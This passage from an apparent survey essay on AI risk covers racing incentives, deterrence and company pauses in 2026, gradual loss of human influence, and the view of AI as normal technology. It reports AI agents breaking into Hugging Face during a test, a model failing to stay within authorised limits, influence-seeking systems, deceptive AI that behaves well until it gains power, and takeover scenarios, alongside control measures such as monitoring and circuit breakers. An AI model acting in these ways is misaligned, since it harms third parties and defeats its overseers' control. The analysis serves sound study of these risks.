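Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show why racing looks attractive and how their objections change this. Each entry below is the value to one country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4, which they lower to 3 | 2, which they lower to 1 |

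With the original numbers, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because they think it could go wrong in many ways. A misaligned AGI could take over, someone could misuse an aligned one, a rival could start a preventive war, repeated disruptions could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Alignment addresses only the first, so a country that won the race with a perfectly obedient AGI would still face the other four.

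Their most detailed example is nuclear war. They share Amodei's worry that AI could weaken deterrence by finding a country's submarines. They add that a government might keep its weapons ready to fire at the first ambiguous warning if it believed, even mistakenly, that an enemy could do this. Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and military AI could leave leaders less time to telephone each other before they act. A race would make these dangers worse by raising tensions and leaving less time to negotiate.

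A race would also undermine the safety research that its supporters rely on. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. They would get advanced systems sooner, as the supporters of racing want, but would understand less about them.

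Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning is less valuable because the country that builds AGI first may not be able to dominate others. A huge lead might let it do so, but a rival only slightly behind could probably defend itself. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, or catch up by stealing its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think current security can't stop a determined state from stealing it. An intelligence explosion might widen the lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the winning AI.

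These objections are good reasons to fear a race, but they don't make holding back the better choice in every case. With the lowered payoffs, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, but a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country can therefore hold back without risking a loss only if it is confident that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a country that starts racing may convince others that they must.

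In 2025, they did not think states were racing to AGI yet. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. That was a fair description of governments, but companies were already competing hard, and that competition alone can lead them to skip precautions.

### Deterrence and cooperation

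In 2025 Hendrycks and co-authors proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Under this proposal, no country would try to build superintelligence because each would expect this response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could buy time but would not work forever. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets. If developers also learned to defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was in training. Deterrence also fails if a government doesn't understand the threat or doesn't believe it. Dung and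 Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to a race. Countries could agree on safety tests and monitoring, or agree not to build AGI until it is safer. To trust such an agreement, each side would need a way to check that the other is keeping it (verification) and a way to punish cheating (enforcement), perhaps through severe economic sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate during the Cold War, so rivalry does not rule this out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that cooperation would be better than a race, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also do not estimate how likely cooperation is, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to pursue it.

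### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Competing companies could also agree to hold back together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model failed. The leading companies tried several forms of restraint in 2026, so their behaviour can be compared with the race model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force from February, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the model, in which a leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows.

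In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They described the same trap as Armstrong and colleagues, but from inside the companies. Because they asked only for the means to slow down, they could sign without agreeing on when anyone should do it.

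Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises.
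2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for anyone else. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Endorsing it was easy, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named global competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to any joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put off its sale while it worked on safety.

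In the model, information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the evaluators would mainly report on precautions. A company that can see its rivals taking care has less reason to fear that taking care itself will make it lose. According to thezvi, companies have so far not given evaluators access to everything an employee would see, partly to protect their trade secrets.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and more in September after further trouble with its agents. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company says that the September pause significantly hurt its competitive position and that it decided to pause without knowing what standards its rivals were following. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after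 tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions don't fit the race model well. In the model, teams choose their precautions once, and nothing goes wrong until somebody has won. OpenAI had an accident during the race, learned from it and stopped, although it had no assurance that anyone else would. But the accident may have changed its commercial interests. A developer whose agents attack other companies could lose customers and face lawsuits or new laws, so pausing can make sense even for a company that cares only about winning.

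### Accords and rivals abroad

On 29 September the leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. According to Amodei, it recommends steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. In the race model, such an agreement changes nothing unless companies also gain less by breaking it. Public promises may reduce that gain a little, because a company that breaks one can lose the trust of its staff and customers, but no company has to pay a penalty.

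Relations with China are a harder problem. China called the proposal to pace the frontier a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips. In the model, these restrictions could lengthen the American lead, which gives the leader more room for precautions, but they could also increase enmity, which takes that room away.

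The White House and China took a first step in September by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would also hold regular talks. A hotline might stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which matters if the greatest danger of a race is war, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

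### From voluntary delay to law

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). No safety incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not going well enough by January.

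Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones, except for safety work. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work. But its smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

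The race model allows a leader to give up part of its lead for safety, so it can accommodate a company that delays its own AI model without an accident or a matching promise from its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over an American rival in that time, but much less of its lead over China. A year-long pause would be a far better test of whether a company will put safety before winning.

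Google gave the other developers a reason to worry about falling behind. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Yet Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The releases and the endorsement are compatible if Google believes that everyone should slow down together but that going first would be foolish, which is the reasoning in the model.

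OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The company wants to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and to require companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one, and that allows regulators to block dangerous training or releases. He argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that refuses could endanger the public. A law would remove that company's advantage, at least within the United States, so companies in a race have a good reason to ask for one.

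Critics suspect that Amodei's plan is self-interested. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that small ones could not afford. The plan applies only to frontier companies, which answers part of the objection, but a start-up that grew into one would face costs that the current leaders can bear more easily. Freedom Bunker also reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. That power could help someone seize control of a country.

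By early December Congress had passed no new law. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei still thought a complete stop was neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks Amodei exaggerates the threat from China, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

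## Gradual loss of human influence

An indefinite pause would stop developers from training more capable AI, but companies and governments could keep handing work to the AI they already had. Each might have a good reason to do so, and the AI might do exactly as it was told. Some writers argue that people could lose control of their future this way without a fast takeoff, a malicious actor or any single failure.

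### The economic route to power

Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument about gradual loss of influence starts with ordinary automation. Employers replace workers once machines can do the job about as well for less money, and the machines may also work faster, for longer and with fewer errors. Governments have similar motives. In 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015.

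AGI would make automation cheaper. Engineers often have to redesign a narrow AI before it can do a new task, so many jobs are not worth automating. An AGI that could learn new tasks by itself would avoid most of that cost. As narrow AI takes over routine work, jobs that require more flexibility than it has make up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to build AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that automating nearly every job would eventually be profitable.

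Many of those jobs involve making decisions. Suppose a company uses an AGI to choose suppliers, and a manager approves every order. If she nearly always agrees with the AGI, her approval delays orders and adds little, and a competitor that skips this step can order sooner. So the company stops asking her. Ten years later, nobody there knows how to choose a supplier, and switching the AGI off would stop production. The company became dependent on the AGI while the AGI was still obedient, so there was never an obvious moment to object. The company would remain dependent even if the AGI later stopped obeying.

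The early steps of the argument describe what employers have done since the Industrial Revolution, but past automation has not made people unnecessary. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited a claim that information technology was contributing to high US unemployment at the time. Unemployment later fell below 4% before the pandemic, even though computers kept improving. The argument therefore depends on AGI, unlike earlier machines, also being able to do the new jobs that automation creates.

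### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would begin with a malicious AI surprising its makers. In the first half of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. A social network can count clicks, for example, but it can't easily measure whether its users are better off. In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence. These systems spread unless developers remove them, because systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed.

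In the discussion below the post, Christiano described how the first half might go wrong. Developers could train an AI to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thought that such an AI might avoid killing anyone. But even after things had gone badly wrong, the videos would look fine, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

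In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that people eventually couldn't take their decisions back because they would have no alternative to the AI systems and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. By then, almost all the actors in the world would be AIs that opposed the change.

This story is less gradual than it sounds. Christiano expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so the slow phase might last just a year or two. He wrote that he was describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. His median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story therefore doesn't show that humans could lose control without a takeoff or misalignment.

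### The economy, culture and the state

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that accepts their rule. If AI removed that need, institutions could stop serving people without anyone deciding that they should.

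Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises predictions of a gradual, effectively irreversible loss of human influence in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then the humans who make economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated content changes which ideas spread and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI runs a state that is effective but gives citizens no real part in governing.

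People who lose power in one area usually defend themselves through another, so it matters that all three change together. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that protects them, and citizens whom the government ignores can persuade others to protest. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes how these defences might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their money to influence policy and public opinion, which would allow them to replace more people and make more money.

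In principle, the connections between the economy, culture and the state could also protect people. People control all three today, so they could use the state to tax the companies and restrict what AI may do. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the companies would win, and the main candidate is competition between countries. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, even if its citizens want the restrictions.

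### A state that no longer depends on wages

An invented country that taxes all income at 30% illustrates how the need for people could disappear. In the table, total income before automation is 100.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits of AI firms | 0 | 270 |
| Other profits | 40 | 15 |
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
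| Share of revenue from AI firms | 0% | 90% |

Before automation, a strike by half the workers would cost the government 30% of its revenue, counting only the tax on their wages. After automation, it would cost 2.5%, while the AI firms could cause a 30% loss by moving a third of their business abroad.

In this scenario, nobody has seized power, and the government is three times as rich and could pay every citizen a generous income. But if a new data centre and a nearby town need the same electricity, a minister has a strong financial reason to favour the data centre. The citizens' income would also depend on the government's continued goodwill. If a later government cut the payments, people who lived on them would have little to fall back on, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

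Citizens could still vote out a government that neglected them. Oil states are a rough precedent for governments that don't need to tax wages. Several monarchies in the Persian Gulf depend largely on oil and gas revenue and give their citizens little say in government. Norway also grew rich from oil, but it remained a democracy because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so a country's source of revenue does not determine how it is governed. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army. If AI did that work too, the government would have one less reason to listen to them.

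### How small harms could add up

In the example, life could remain comfortable throughout, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that ends in collapse. In this process, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions make society less resilient, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts it with the usual picture, which she calls decisive risk, where a huge, abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

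Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, riots break out, and governments are too busy at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

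The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario compound, because each one removes something people would need to recover from the others. A healthy society could probably survive the same blackout, because people would believe official instructions, businesses would have savings, and other countries would send help. By 2040, a government in the scenario can't count on any of these.

The scenario explains how a collapse might happen, but it gives little idea of how likely one is. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much disruption would be too much, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is also evidence that a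 connected world can absorb a severe shock. The scenario also involves a malicious actor, who orchestrates the cyberattack, though a natural disaster could set off the same collapse.

Accumulative and decisive risks call for different precautions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many bodies monitor individual sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Those bodies might still miss the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because an economy can grow and its power grid can run reliably while people lose influence over both.

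### Would owners and voters let it happen?

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely because they leave out opposition. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show a society sliding into catastrophe while hardly anyone resists. People form movements, change laws and refuse to use things. They also act on what they expect to happen, as customers do when they withdraw their money from a bank because they have heard it will fail.

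This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička is right that a forecast of political change has to include politics, but he does not claim that resistance would end well. He argues that expectation of the singularity alone could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", and that major conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

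*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises a related objection, that people could deal with the problems as they appear. An AI takeover or a coup may not be noticed until it is too late to stop, but a gradual loss of influence gives people more time. Voters could tax AI firms more heavily after the first signs that wages were disappearing, and give every citizen shares in the firms before the state stopped needing citizens' taxes.

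*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* is much less hopeful. It questions whether people could coordinate to stop using AI if they can't even coordinate to pause its development. A pause requires only a few companies to cooperate, whereas almost every business and government would have a reason to use AI that does a job better. Owners are in a similar position to voters. A shareholder who insists on human managers may lose money to one who doesn't, and some owners might knowingly accept losing control later in exchange for decades of wealth.

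The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. More than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly asked for the means to slow down, which shows that people can organise against a danger before it arrives. But by early December their appeal had not produced a law in the United States. Correction seems most likely where a country can act alone without losing much to its rivals. It could keep human judges, for example, but would find it much harder to keep humans in charge of air defence if an enemy's AI reacted in a fraction of the time.

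### Does the argument assume misalignment?

Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could happen without an obvious failure of alignment. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes this, arguing that the convincing versions depend either on misaligned AI or on power passing to a small group of people. For example, a president with an aligned AI could ask it whether a reform would leave her powerless. If it honestly said yes, she could drop the reform. The danger would then be that people like her kept too much power, which is closer to the problem of a deliberate seizure of power.

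In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman made a similar point to Christiano. He thought a half-lost future would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

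One possible reply is that an AI can be loyal to an institution rather than to the people in it. A finance ministry might train its AI to protect state revenue, and the AI might then advise every new minister to favour the AI firms. It would be doing its job, and a minister who rejected its advice would have to explain the lost revenue. Humans already run institutions like this. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends the money.

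The British monarchy is a poor example of a quiet loss of power. Parliament's forces defeated Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in the revolution of 1688. The people involved knew what was at stake. If AI took power from people in this way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

The argument does not require an AI that schemes or disobeys. But if AI gave everyone honest advice, the argument would require that people were unable to act on it because they feared losing to their rivals. Solving alignment would not remove this cooperation problem, but it would make the problem easier to see, so the argument is considerably stronger if the AI's advice is bad or biased.

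### When a loss of influence is a catastrophe

Losing influence could be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, even though it kills nobody by itself. Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one, alongside extinction. They also describe a milder loss, in which people are safe and comfortable but have no purpose, because AI is better at everything that used to give their lives meaning.

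Handing over decisions can also be sensible. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, gives up control for a few hours and is usually better off. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

But the patient can choose another surgeon next time. Whether a loss of influence is a catastrophe depends largely on whether people could reverse it, since they might have misjudged the AI or might change their minds. A bad decision to delegate would do harm, but people could recover from it if it were reversible. Otherwise the whole future would depend on the AI being as good as they thought, which would be partly a matter of luck.

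### What the evidence can show

There is recent evidence that people delegate important judgements to AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on AI to read the agents' transcripts and did not have time to check all of its work in detail. This resembles the manager who stops checking orders, but the investigators chose this arrangement, warned readers about it and wrote their own conclusions.

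Records of AI incidents can also miss a gradual loss of human influence. Grey and Segerie report that by 2025 a public database held over 1,000 cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. A bank that let AI decide every loan application would not appear in it if the AI made no mistakes. According to Chin, developers' tests typically cover dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. A gradual loss would be hard to find by testing a model, because it depends on how companies and governments use the model.

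Researchers could better measure disempowerment by checking how often people overrule an AI's decisions, whether they could still do the work without it, and how much a government would lose if its citizens stopped working. Even a complete count of the decisions made by AI would not measure disempowerment, since a company can delegate thousands of trivial choices and keep control of the few that matter. Surveys of how many firms use AI have the same weakness, although slow adoption would leave more time to respond.

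## The view that no catastrophe is likely

Some sceptics think AI will spread slowly enough for people to deal with its dangers much as they dealt with those of cars and electricity. Others doubt that anyone will build AGI soon. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still think it will be lethal.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is among the best-known people who doubt that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but deny that people must therefore lose control of it. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They describe what they consider the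 median outcome but give no probabilities, including for a catastrophe.

### How inventions spread

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. Researchers invent a new method, such as the language model, companies build products with it, and people and organisations slowly learn to use those products. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

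Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors were already treating. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

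If they are right, AI will take decades to transform the economy, and the figures for 2026 fit that so far. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that pace, it would pass 50% in a little under five years. But a firm that uses AI for one small task counts as much as a firm that uses it for everything. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

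McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) shows a similar gap among companies. The share of large firms that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Earnings are an imperfect measure, because competition can lead firms to pass the gains on to customers. Still, a sudden economic transformation would probably have affected them.

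All this is much better evidence about jobs than about danger. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by distinguishing what an AI can do from how much power it has to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence usually think that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the relevant comparison is between an AI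 and people who have AI to help them.

They expect AI to far outperform people in only a few real-world tasks, mainly those where speed is decisive, as in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Some evidence now counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test in 2025, because people often give to charity willingly. The distinction is fair, but it makes their prediction hard to check, since no responsible experimenter would try to talk people into doing themselves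 serious harm.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a similar idea mathematically. In the model, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. Its chance of a productive test is therefore β + (1 − β)r.

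Suppose one agent has an intelligence of 0.9, another has 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. Their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the first agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. If productive hypotheses are rarer, its advantage grows, but never beyond nine times (0.9 / 0.1).

Each test also takes the same time no matter who runs it. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as they are in software, and 902 when they were slow, as in a laboratory. In the software case, requiring permission for certain steps reduced a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

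The model shows why a highly intelligent AI might still have to wait for experiments. But the limit of nine follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as skill in choosing what to test, and an AI that invented a much quicker test could exceed that limit. Luuk also accepts that the delays protect people less where everything happens on computers, which is where the agents that broke into Hugging Face operated.

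### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve everything an AI does. Like the manager who stops checking her company's orders, the human would become a rubber stamp, or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer methods that engineers already use:

- auditing a system before and after release
- monitoring it, so that people can step in when it behaves oddly
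- giving it access only to what its task requires
- making its actions reversible
- installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically at a set limit, as stock exchanges did after the flash crash

They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to help, because AI that people cannot control is too unreliable to sell. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their counterexample, because the harm is hard to trace to a product, companies have copied each other's recommendation feeds, and regulators have been slow. They think some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others will resemble social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis,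 so their optimism about arms races does not cover the danger of a war between states.

"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates misalignment with a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. The paper argues that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so a machine that takes commands too literally would never get access to the world's resources. A deceptive machine might behave well until it had power, but the paper treats this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by testing for deception, examining the system's internals and using other AI to help.

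The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, when nobody had given them important work, and most of them ran on an unreleased model.

A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's view can reply that the missing controls, such as monitoring, were ordinary ones, and that Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents without a breakthrough in alignment. This is a good reply, and it suggests that ordinary controls might have been enough in this case, but one of the companies best placed to use them did not. Their view is partly a prediction that people will keep control and partly advice on how to do so, and the prediction can fail if people ignore the advice.

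### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost of building it keeps falling. They also argue that if a few companies supplied everyone, a fault in one model could affect everything built on it.

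A further reason to rely on defenses outside the model is that a model often cannot tell what its user intends. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a fraudster. A model that refused would frustrate the marketers, while email filters and safer browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, proponents of this view would similarly rely on controlling materials and equipment.

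The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted their argument about jobs but not the one about safety, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore does not protect against misuse, and their case depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

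People who think no catastrophe is likely can point to a precedent in cybersecurity. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Because defenders have better access to their own systems, these programs became mainly tools of defence. The precedent is less reassuring in biology, where attackers may have the advantage. Controls on materials that stop a handful of skilled attackers might also fail if AI gave many more people the necessary ability, as Righetti estimates it could.

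Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they say that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming because the government is bad at ordinary policymaking. That is a serious difficulty for their proposal, which works only if someone builds the defences. Restricting models might gain only a few months, as they argue, but defenders could use that time to repair their systems. They accept this when they say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

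### Present harms and asteroids

An older objection concerns priorities. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures such as AGI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought worrying about AGI distracted people from more immediate threats.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument today. If AI is normal technology, they say, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. They think people and organisations would cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, as factory owners used machines in the Industrial Revolution. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

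The objection implies that concern about catastrophe crowds out work on present harms. This can happen when the same official or grant has to cover both. But in 2024, amid heated argument in California over catastrophic risk, US state legislatures considered about 700 bills on AI and passed dozens of them. Legislators evidently still had time for AI, although these totals don't show which harms they addressed.

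Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the objection by comparing AGI with asteroids. A large impact is unlikely in any one lifetime, but it would be so destructive that looking for asteroids is still worthwhile. They argue that a small chance of catastrophe from AGI also justifies some preparation.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected the astronomers' ignorance of its path, and further observations resolved the question. They argue that catastrophic misalignment is "speculative" in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. But the astronomers did not ignore YR4 while they were uncertain, so this comparison, like the earlier asteroid comparison, supports paying for research.

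The case for restricting AI is much weaker than the case for watching for asteroids. Telescopes are cheap and take away nobody's freedom, while a ban on certain models would restrict freedom and might concentrate power. Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are little more than personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count.

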